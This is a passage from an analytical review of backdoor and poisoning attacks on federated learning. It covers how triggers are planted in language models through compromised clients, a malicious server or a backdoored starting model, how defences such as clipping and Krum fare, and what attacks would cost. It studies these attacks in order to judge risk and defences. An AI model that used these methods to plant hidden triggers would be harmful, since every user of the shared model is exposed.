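The guarantee covers a number of malicious clients rather than a share of the population. With G groups, the gap can't exceed G, so the proof covers at most G/2 malicious clients. If a million phones were split into 100 groups, the guarantee would cover at most 50 malicious phones. At $25 each, those would cost an attacker about $1,250. An attacker with more phones would not necessarily succeed, because each group would have 10,000 phones and one malicious phone is unlikely to control its group completely. For 20 institutions in ten groups, a guarantee against up to five would be much more useful, because five is a quarter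 of the institutions.

The vote adds computation mainly when people use the system, since every prediction requires running all the models. A keyboard that had to run 100 models for each word would be impractical on most phones. More groups would allow a stronger guarantee, but each model would learn from fewer clients.

### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the updates. Suppose 100 clients send updates for one parameter and the sum is +50. Every client may have sent about +0.5, or one may have sent +50 while the other updates cancelled each other out. Without secure aggregation, the server would see each update and notice the +50.

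Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so the server can't measure the length of an update for clipping or the distances between updates for Krum. FLAME, FAROS and FedSurrogate also need individual updates. CARVY-FL needs them once, to form the groups, after which each group could in principle train with secure aggregation.

Secure aggregation may also reduce the number of clients the attacker has to replace, because even if the operator notices that something is wrong with the global model, it can't trace the problem to particular clients and ban them.

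Clients could clip their own updates before masking them, but an attacker who controls a device can skip that step unless device attestation catches the change. Another option is a range proof, which shows cryptographically that an update is within the limit and reveals nothing else about it. In 2019, *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* described efficient range proofs for this purpose as an open research problem. The later *Hammer and Anvil* describes clipping as practical under secure aggregation, because operators can use such proofs to enforce the limit efficiently.

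An operator can add noise to the total, or train the finished model on clean data, without seeing individual updates. The operator could therefore combine clipping with clean training while keeping updates secret. In the tests with 20 clients, that combination raised the number of malicious clients needed from one to four. Combinations that require inspecting individual updates, such as Krum with clean training, raised it to more than eight.

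## Language models: client counts, and attacks through the server or the starting model

Researchers tested most of the attacks and defences above on small image classifiers. Large language models have hundreds of times as many parameters, and few organisations train one from scratch. Organisations usually fine-tune an existing model instead, training it further on their own examples. According to *FedGraph*, a federation that does this typically has a few dozen to a few hundred institutions with powerful graphics cards. An attacker who controls one of them would normally take part in every round, so the effort an attack takes depends on how many institutions the attacker must control and whether it can succeed without controlling any.

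### Fine-tuning with small added matrices

Sending billions of parameters back and forth every round would be slow. Many projects therefore use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, in which clients keep the original model fixed and train only some small added matrices, known as an adapter. For a square matrix W with d rows and d columns, the fine-tuned model uses:

W′ = W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, where r is the adapter's rank. If d is 1,000 and r is 4, W has a million parameters, while A and B together have 8,000.

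Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, describe the procedure:

1. The server sends every client the original model and an adapter.
2. Each client trains the adapter on its own examples of instructions and answers.
3. The clients send back their adapters. The server averages them and sends out the result.
4. The clients and the server repeat steps 2 and 3 until training converges.

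In *FedGraph*, a rank-32 adapter for a LLaMA 2 model had 16.8 million parameters, compared with 6.7 billion in the full model. At four bytes per parameter, a client would send 67 megabytes per round instead of 27 gigabytes. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) notes that this traffic grows roughly in proportion to the rank.

A malicious client saves as much communication as an honest one. But every client still has to run the whole model while it trains the adapter, and 6.7 billion parameters take up 13 gigabytes even at two bytes each, which is more memory than most phones have available. The attack adds almost no computation. The malicious clients in *FedGraph* train on poisoned text and enlarge their updates by a fifth, and they don't need a trigger generator.

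LoRA can also weaken a malicious update. The server averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately, and the model multiplies the two averages. If one client in ten makes a change that requires new values in both matrices, each average keeps 10% of those values, so the product is 1% of the intended change. If three of the ten clients make the same change, the product is 9%. The update is weakened less when the clients' A matrices are similar, as they are early in training.

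A lower LoRA rank seems to make a model harder to backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) trained single adapters on data with 25 poisoned examples. The attack succeeded 52% of the time at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, though rank 8 was enough for the ordinary task. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) also found that a higher rank made models easier to backdoor. Neither result comes from federated training, but an operator that chose a low rank to reduce traffic might also increase the number of clients an attacker needs.

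### The rare-word attack

An early result for text suggested that an attacker needs very few clients. In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, Yoo and Kwak (2022) trained all of DistilBERT, a small language model, without LoRA. Their trigger was one or more meaningless letter pairs, such as "cf", that almost never occur in ordinary text.

The malicious client first trains honestly, then adjusts only the embeddings of the trigger words until any text containing those words gets the label the attacker wants. In DistilBERT, an embedding has 768 numbers, so adjusting the embeddings of three trigger words changes 2,304 of the model's 66 million parameters.

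This takes few resources because honest clients barely change the embeddings of words missing from their own text. If the attacker adds 5 to one number in such an embedding and nine honest clients leave it unchanged, the average change is +0.5, and honest clients don't reverse it in later rounds. Accuracy on ordinary text doesn't suffer either, since that text does not contain the words.

Honest clients still change the rest of the model, and the trigger has to keep working as it changes. Yoo and Kwak therefore had the attacker train the embeddings on both the current global model and one saved from an earlier round. This raised the final success rate by 1 to 10 percentage points and took little extra storage and computation.

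With 0.1% of clients malicious, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. On 20News, a set of articles on twenty news topics, 0.3% was enough for what Yoo and Kwak call adequate performance. The experiments had only 100 clients, so both shares amount to less than one client. Yoo and Kwak simulated them by spacing out the attacks, using the same formula as the 2019 study of handwritten digits. With ten clients per round, 0.1% means one attack every 100 rounds, and 0.3% means one about every 33.

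The SST-2 test lasted 200 rounds, so about two malicious updates produced the backdoor. If clients had been selected at random, an attacker with that share would have had a 13% chance of never being selected.

The server's use of momentum probably helped the attack. Each round repeated 90% of the previous round's change before adding the new one. If honest clients don't change an embedding, a single malicious change to it adds up over the following rounds to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or ten times its first effect. This offsets the averaging over ten clients, which divides the change by ten. With 100 clients per round and the same momentum, the total would be only a tenth of the change the attacker submitted.

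In the million-phone system, an attacker would need 100 phones to get one turn every 100 rounds. Each update would have a tenth of the weight it had in the experiment, so the attacker would need 1,000 phones to match the experiment's total weight. Yoo and Kwak acknowledge that the malicious share may be much smaller in systems with more than 10,000 clients.

The attack needed more clients when the model had to write text instead of choosing a label. When the attacker controlled 3% of clients, a headline generator produced the exact fake headline the attacker wanted 63% of the time. With 5% of clients, it did so 85% of the time.

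Norm clipping barely reduced the backdoor's final success rate, because the attack changes so few parameters. Median aggregation stopped the attack, since most clients send a change of nearly zero for the trigger words. But computing the median was so slow that training took four to five times as long. LoRA should also block this form of the attack, because clients that send only adapters can't change the word embeddings.

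### Client counts for large models

*FedGraph* also reports how the success rate depends on the number of compromised clients. All ten clients took part in every round, and the malicious ones poisoned half of their data from the start. The table gives success rates for LLaMA 2 under plain averaging, apparently all on a task in which the trigger makes the model insult the user.

| Attack | Trigger | 1 client | 2 clients | 3 clients | 4 clients |
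|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | One made-up word | 13.3% | 15.3% | 72.6% | 70.7% |
| CTBA | Three terms together | 37.0% | 24.2% | 62.1% | 92.0% |
| MTBA | Any one of three terms | 0% | 2.0% | 20.0% | 52.5% |
| Sleeper | A statement of the year | 0% | 2.1% | 30.9% | 44.2% |
| VPI | A phrase naming a topic | 0% | 36.0% | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Average | | 10.0% | 15.9% | 37.9% | 68.1% |

The jump from 15% to 73% for BadNets suggests a threshold at three clients, but single figures in this table are unreliable. For example, VPI's success rate fell from 36% to 4% when the attacker controlled one more client. Using only 100 test prompts would normally shift a rate by about five percentage points, so results must vary a lot between training runs. The averages are more informative, and they show that attackers with one or two clients out of ten usually achieved little.

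*FedGraph* reports a perplexity of about 256,000 with plain averaging, which casts more doubt on these results. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and guessing at random from LLaMA 2's vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces would score 32,000. No operator would deploy a model that does worse than random guessing, so the attacks may not meet the usual condition that a backdoored model still does its ordinary job.

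Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in models of the same size, with ten clients, rank 4 and 100 rounds. When 10% of each affected client's examples were poisoned, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time with one affected client and more than 60% of the time with four.

Other work on language models assumes that a large share of clients are malicious. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), which studies clients that train a model to give harmful answers, assumes 20% to 50%.

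One attacker can be enough if there is no server. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), participants exchange adapters directly with their neighbours. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on the worst-affected honest participant. A likely reason is that each participant combines adapters from only a few neighbours, which gives a malicious one more weight. The 100% figure is for that participant alone, so the backdoor may not have reached everyone.

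### Effect against detection

Adding clients makes the attack stronger but also easier to notice. Malicious clients share a goal, so their updates resemble each other more than honest ones do. The defence in *FedGraph* links clients whose updates point in similar directions and rejects those whose pattern of links differs from the majority's. These are averages over the same five attacks:

| Compromised clients | Success without the defence | Malicious updates caught | Success with the defence |
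|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 32% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 16% | 85% | 0% |
| 3 | 38% | 65% | 7% |
| 4 | 68% | 96% | 0% |

When there is only one attacker, no other attacker's updates resemble its own, and the defence missed about two-thirds of them, but those updates rarely produced a working backdoor. The defence's main failure was against Sleeper with three clients, where it caught only 17% of the attack's updates and the attack succeeded 34% of the time.

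Instead of adding clients, an attacker could try to get more from each one. When the four malicious clients poisoned 80% of their data instead of 20%, the average success rate without the defence rose from 28% to 75%, but the defence also caught more of their updates. Enlarging updates, which made one client enough in 2018, worked badly. Doubling them made the model produce meaningless repetition, and when Yoo and Kwak tried model replacement, the model learned neither the ordinary task nor the backdoor. Attackers on language models therefore seem to lack the easiest substitute for additional clients.

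### Poisoned data without compromised clients

The affected clients in Zhao and colleagues' experiments were honest, but they trained on public or crowd-sourced data in which the attacker had put poisoned examples. When all ten clients had such data, poisoning 2% of their examples was enough for a success rate above 70%. When only four clients had it, with 10% of their examples (4% of all the data) poisoned, the success rate was lower, just over 60%.

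Krum kept the attack's success rate near zero when fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, but became ineffective once most did. *ProtegoFed* (2026) also found existing defences ineffective when poisoned examples were scattered among all clients, and proposes that clients work together to find and remove those examples.

Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the cost of injecting poisoned data at no more than $100. That price covers placing the data but doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. If ten institutions each trained on 10,000 examples, a 2% poisoning rate would mean 200 poisoned examples at each, and the attacker doesn't control which datasets the institutions choose.

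### A malicious server

The server's operator can plant a backdoor without controlling any clients. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, a June 2026 study, the operator makes a question-answering model recommend a particular clinic when a patient asks for one. The operator infers from the clients' updates which words their training text probably contained, uses another language model to write similar questions and answers, and trains the finished model on them just before release.

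The server could skip the reconstruction and use invented medical questions. In one test, this attack had a success rate of 93%, but the quality of ordinary answers fell from 7.7 to 4.7 out of 10. With reconstructed text, quality stayed at 7.4 in a comparable test. The extra computation needed for reconstruction mainly keeps the model useful, so that nobody notices the attack.

The study measured these costs for a model with 8 billion parameters and four clients, on a professional graphics card:

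| Stage | Unit cost | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 4.5 seconds per round | 9.3 minutes |
| Recovering words from updates | 26.0 seconds per update | 43.3 minutes |
| Writing new examples | 24.9 seconds and 5,626 tokens per update | 41.5 minutes and 562,600 tokens |
| Final training on poisoned text | Once | 6.2 minutes |

The attack adds about 91 minutes in total, based on 100 updates, or 20% of those the server received. With 5% of updates, it succeeded 90% to 100% of the time across two datasets and two ways of training. If time and token use fall in proportion, that would take about 27 minutes and 141,000 tokens, the pieces of text by which language model providers charge. With 2% of updates, the success rate ranged from 64% to 100%.

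LoRA made this attack harder too. With LLaMA 3.1, the success rate fell from 93% at rank 1,024 to about 74% at rank 512. The main tests left out ranks of 256 and below because those adapters trained poorly, so it is unclear how well the attack would work at ranks 4 and 32, which the studies of malicious clients used.

Secure aggregation did not help, because the server could recover enough from the sum of the updates. Clients can weaken the backdoor by training the finished model a little more on their own data. After 100 small steps on 500 question-and-answer pairs, the backdoor's success rate dropped from 95% to 8%.

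The attacker has to run the server or work with someone who does. *When the Aggregator Cheats* concedes that such an attacker often has simpler options, such as editing the model directly or secretly adding instructions to users' questions.

### A backdoored starting model

An outsider may be able to reach every client at once by tampering with their starting model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested an indirect version of this attack in *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*. The attacker gives a large language model hidden instructions to add a trigger and a wrong label to some of the training examples it generates for the server. The server trains a small classifier on 10,000 of the generated examples and sends it to the clients, which train it honestly for 50 rounds.

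The next table compares this with an attack by one compromised client that did not enlarge its updates. AG News has four topics. The ranges cover even and uneven data. The last column shows how often a model gave the attacker's label without any attack.

| Dataset | Clients | Backdoored start | One compromised client | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100, 15 per round | 99.5–99.8% | 64–66% | 11–22% |
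| AG News | 100, 15 per round | 94–96% | 7–8% | 1–2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100, 15 per round | 74–79% | 6–11% | 1–8% |
| SST-2 | 10, all in every round | 99.8% | 100% | 25–42% |
| AG News | 10, all in every round | 96–99% | 99% | 1% |

With 100 clients, the backdoored starting model did much better than the compromised client. It should work just as well with a million, because every client begins with the same backdoor. Among ten institutions, one compromised client was enough, and the backdoored starting model offered no advantage. Against the large models in 2026, though, one compromised client in ten achieved little. Client counts from small text classifiers probably don't carry over to large models trained with LoRA, because the classifiers only had to choose among a few labels and their clients trained all the parameters.

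The backdoor faded only slightly over the 50 rounds. Li and colleagues point out that a well-prepared model needs few rounds to converge, which gives honest training less time to remove the backdoor. Their result does not show that a backdoor would survive the 500 to 10,000 rounds typical of training on phones. They also do not estimate what it would take to get a tampered model to an operator, which is the main effort this attack requires.

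Later work suggests that LoRA makes such a backdoor harder to remove. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) found that fine-tuning with LoRA often leaves a backdoor in the original model intact. LoRA keeps the original parameters fixed, so honest training can counteract the backdoor only through the small matrices that LoRA adds. These tests were not federated, but federated clients that use LoRA have the same restriction.

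## Budgets for phones, connected devices and institutions

None of the studies discussed so far estimates the cost of a complete backdoor attack. The budgets below combine their figures to estimate that cost for three targets: a keyboard app, a network of cameras and a group of hospitals. Many of the assumptions are guesses, so the totals show only the rough scale of the cost.

### A keyboard app

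The first budget is for a keyboard app with a billion installations. It assumes that:

- all billion phones train one model
- the attacker controls 0.01% of them, the most that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for model poisoning
- each phone costs $25
- the server picks 1,000 phones at random per round.

The attacker then needs 100,000 phones, which cost $2.5 million, not counting the cost of breaking into them and keeping the attack going. The server picks a malicious phone about once every ten rounds, so the attacker gets about 300 chances to submit an update in a run of 3,000 rounds.

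In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain that Google trains separate keyboard models for different languages and countries, so the first assumption is wrong for Google's keyboard. They estimate that 0.8 million to 16.6 million phones are available to train each model, with at least 6,500 taking part in a round. An attacker interested in one language therefore needs far fewer phones than an estimate based on a billion installations.

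The table compares the billion-phone case with two of Google's models, at $25 per phone and for three levels of control:

- 0.01% of the population, as above.
- Enough phones to match the total weight of the malicious updates in Neves's test, where one client in 1,000 took part about 15 times in rounds of ten. The total weight was 1.5.
- 1% of the population, the share below which *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* found backdoors becoming less successful, even when the attacker kept its updates within a size limit.

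| Model | Phones | Rounds | 0.01% | Same weight as Neves | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all users | 1 billion | 3,000 (assumed) | 100,000 ($2.5 million) | 500,000 ($12.5 million) | 10 million ($250 million) |
| US English | 13 million | 2,800 | 1,300 ($32,500) | 7,000 ($174,000) | 130,000 ($3.25 million) |
| Portuguese in Portugal | 0.83 million | 530 | 83 ($2,075) | 2,350 ($59,000) | 8,300 ($207,500) |

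The cheapest column is the least certain, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor with 0.01% of clients by using model replacement, which clipping is designed to stop. The middle column assumes that small updates add up over the whole run. A keyboard attack could need more phones than that, because honest training would undo some of the updates' effect and because Neves's model classified small pictures. For the smaller populations, engineers may cost more than the phones. At $100,000, they would cost three times as much as the 1,300 phones for US English.

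Google's privacy measures also limit the attacker. In 2023, Google began to require differential privacy for all future language models in its keyboard. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one phone can affect the model. The system clips each update to a maximum length and adds random noise. *Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) reports a maximum length of 5 in live training on English keyboards.

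In the models that Xu and colleagues describe, the noise in any one direction is typically seven times as large as the biggest change a single phone can make. One malicious update would be lost in that noise, but many matching updates might not be. An attacker with 0.01% of the phones for US English would send about 1,820 updates. If they all pushed in the same direction, they would add up to 1,820 times one phone's maximum, while the noise, drawn afresh in each of the 2,800 rounds, would partly cancel out and add up to only about 370 times that maximum. The 18 million honest updates in the same run are a bigger obstacle than the noise.

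These limits depend on phones following the protocol. Xu and colleagues state that their privacy guarantee covers well-behaved clients. In the two models they trained with secure aggregation, the phones clip their own updates, so a hijacked phone could skip that step unless attestation caught it.

An attacker may also have to keep control of its phones for weeks. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), Google trained a keyboard model in three weeks with a system that uses protected areas of processors, compared with two months for the previous production model. Google then tested the model on live users, with 3.5 million phones in each group, measuring typing speed and how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions. Such a test could reveal a general loss of quality, but probably not a backdoor that reacts to one rare phrase. The new system can also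 provide the same privacy with less noise, so a malicious update would have less to overcome.

### Experiments at practical shares

The main evidence that large deployments resist poisoning comes from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who tested attacks with the small shares of malicious clients they consider practical. In data poisoning, these clients trained on wrongly labelled examples. In model poisoning, they trained the model to make more mistakes and, if the server used plain averaging, made their updates vastly larger. The table gives the model's accuracy under plain averaging.

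| Dataset | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for FEMNIST. Those above come from its introduction, which reports drops of 10 percentage points for model poisoning and 2 for data poisoning. Its results section reports drops of about 2 and 5 points, respectively.

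When the server used norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean as a defence, the attacks lowered accuracy by no more than 1 percentage point at these shares on all three datasets. In most cases the drop stayed below 1 point even when 1% of clients were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest model-poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points under norm clipping and did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean.

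The results for plain averaging are weaker evidence than they appear, because the score is the highest accuracy the model reached during the run. At a 0.01% share, the attacker could expect to take part in only one to three rounds per run. One enormous update can ruin the model, but the score still reflects the accuracy it reached before that update. This measure is defensible because an operator could restore the earlier version. But if the server picked 1,000 phones per round, the attacker would first take part after about ten rounds, when the model had learned very little.

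The simulated populations were also too small to represent such a low share. On CIFAR-10, 0.01% of the clients would be a tenth of a client, and for the shopping records it would be half a client.

The results with clipping should carry over better to rounds with more clients, because each clipped update then has less weight. Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the number of clients per round and saw no noticeable effect, except for model poisoning under plain averaging.

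All these attacks were untargeted, so the experiments do not show whether large systems resist backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an attacker can use wrongly labelled data to plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, while untargeted attacks using such data have no effect even on an unprotected system.

### Cameras and routers

The second budget, for connected devices, depends mainly on how many of them run the target application. It uses Mozaffari and colleagues' assumptions that a hijacked device costs $1 and that the attacker can't tell which devices run the application.

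Suppose the application has 100,000 clients and the attacker wants 1% of them, or 1,000 real clients. The last column is for a three-week attack in which a tenth of the devices drop out each week and the attacker replaces them.

| Devices that run the application | All devices of this kind | Devices to buy | Purchase | With replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 1 million | $1 million | $1.3 million |
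| 1% | 10 million | 100,000 | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| 10% | 1 million | 10,000 | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,300 |

In every row, the attacker has to control 1% of all devices of that kind. In the first row, that is a third as many devices as in the four criminal networks that authorities disrupted in March 2026, so the attacker could run out of available devices before running out of money. If 0.1% were enough to plant the backdoor, each total would be a tenth as large.

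The attack could be cheapest against security software. *Cross Device Federated Intrusion Detector for Early Stage Botnet Propagation in IoT* (Famera, Shukla and Bhunia, 2023) proposes a system in which connected devices jointly train a model to recognise the spread of malware, and also examines whether a participating device could poison the model. If every device ran such a detector, anyone who hijacked a device would also control a real client. A criminal network could use the devices it already had, and would benefit directly from a backdoor that made the detector overlook the network's traffic. Famera and colleagues tested their system on a dataset of recorded malware traffic, so it is a possible target rather than a known one.

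### Twenty hospitals

The third budget is for 20 hospitals that train a model together. If they have equal weight, one malicious hospital supplies 5% of the updates in every round. After 100 rounds, its updates have a total weight of 5, about 18 times what an attacker with 0.01% of the phones gets from the whole US English run. If the server instead weights updates by data size, a hospital with a fifth of all the records has a weight of 20%.

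The attacker does not need to buy any devices, and the computing costs very little. The main burdens are getting access to a hospital's training system and the risk of being caught. None of the studies gives a figure for either, so the next table uses two invented numbers: access costs $50,000 per hospital, and each hospital has a 10% chance of discovering the attack, independently of the others. The number of hospitals comes from the tests in *Hammer and Anvil*, where the attacker knew the defence and saw every honest update.

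| Defence | Hospitals needed | Cost of access | Chance that at least one discovers the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, clipping or Krum | 1 | $50,000 | 10% |
| Clipping and training on clean data | 4 | $200,000 | 34% |
| Krum and training on clean data | At least 9 | At least $450,000 | At least 61% |

A good defence therefore raises both the cost and the risk for the attacker. The risk may matter more to someone who could go to prison. Large language models could also be harder targets, because in the tests with ten clients, attackers who controlled one or two of them usually achieved little.

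### Contracts, insiders and break-ins

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical among institutions, because contracts bind the participants and professional staff maintain their software. Either several institutions would have to break the contract together, or one would have to hack the others and risk criminal charges. An outside attacker would have to break into a large organisation and stay there, because model poisoning takes many rounds. They contrast this with ordinary data breaches, which they describe as short-lived and able only to steal information.

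The argument about collusion is convincing if the attack needs nine hospitals, but less so if it needs only one. A single employee with access to the training system would not have to break in or persuade another institution to join. The contract binds the hospital and may give it a reason to supervise its staff, but it can't prevent an employee from acting alone. Professional maintenance is also little help if the attacker is one of the maintenance staff.

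Some break-ins last a long time. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Hid Vasilek Backdoor in VMware Tools During 2-Year Russian Healthcare Intrusion* (2026), a Belarus-aligned group called the Cyber Partisans spent nearly two years in the network of a Russian healthcare organisation. The backdoor in the title is a program for controlling computers remotely, not a hidden behaviour in a model. The Russian security company Solar discovered the intrusion in December 2025 and traced the first signs to early 2024.

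The intruders disguised their malware as part of VMware Tools, a legitimate program already on the machines. The malware let them run commands and transfer files, so they could do more than steal information. They also stayed far longer than a typical training run lasts. The organisation's network had trusted links to many smaller medical institutions. If several hospitals in a federation shared such links, one break-in might give access to all of them, and the cost would not rise with each hospital as it does in the table.

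Nothing in the report suggests that the group touched a machine-learning model. Solar thinks the intruders avoided doing damage because the access was valuable for spying and for attacks on the linked institutions. The case shows that a long intrusion into a healthcare network is possible, but intruders with such access may prefer to use it for something other than tampering with a model.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted data poisoning among 50 institutions. Some of the institutions' customers or patients supplied mislabelled data, either spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions. The effect on accuracy was negligible, even under plain averaging. These experiments cover dishonest customers or patients, but an insider could change a hospital's entire training set. In the 2026 study of health records, the model did worse than chance when the two largest clients inverted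 their labels.

### What else the attacker could do with the access

Even an affordable attack may be a poor use of the money. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a team that can run malicious code on many phones could use that access to steal passwords, commit advertising or bank fraud, or demand ransoms. The team could also change the app on those phones directly to make it behave as if its model were corrupted.

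This argument applies best to hijacked phones. A phone that the attacker bought for $25 has no other user to rob. Fraud and changes to the app also affect only the phones the attacker controls, whereas a backdoor in the shared model could reach everyone who uses it. If the attacker controlled 0.01% of the phones, the backdoor could reach 10,000 users for each one. The phones would then cost a quarter of a cent per user, or 25 cents if the attack needed a 1% share. To profit from placing an advertisement in a keyboard, the attacker would have to earn more than that from the average user, and only users who typed the trigger phrase would see it.

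The return also depends on the trigger. An attacker who uses a pixel trigger has to plant the backdoor during training and then alter each picture. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this strictly weaker than an adversarial attack, which only requires altering the picture so that an unmodified model gets it wrong. An attacker who can alter the picture may therefore not need malicious clients.

On CIFAR-10, the triggers of DOPA and the multi-target attack already worked at least half the time on models with no backdoor. Planting the backdoor might be worthwhile if the attacker gets only one attempt, but it adds little if the attacker can keep trying.

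A backdoor that reacts to natural inputs is more useful to an attacker because it works on inputs the attacker never touches. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. With adversarial changes, the attacker would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards. A backdoor would affect every car that used the model, with no further work. The attacker could also choose a trigger that only they have, such as a special pair of glasses, and so control when the backdoor acts without editing any digital image.

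The low-light backdoor in Kaur and colleagues' surveillance experiment was of this kind, and a criminal could benefit from it just by waiting until night.

Natural triggers can be harder to plant if honest clients have correctly labelled examples of them. A rare advertisement would be an easier trigger to plant than an ordinary car colour because few honest clients would have pictures of it, but fewer cars would pass it.

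### Evidence of real attacks

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone planting a backdoor in a deployed model through federated learning. *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) discusses examples from healthcare, finance, connected devices and autonomous vehicles. It draws on academic research and industry reports as well as documented incidents, so it may not include an attack on a live system in each field. It also covers data poisoning in general, including attacks that only make a model less accurate.

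The lack of confirmed cases fits the argument that attackers have better uses for their access. But it is weak evidence that no attack has happened, because an operator may never notice a successful backdoor. A user who saw "Bing" suggested after "search online using" would have no reason to suspect an attack.
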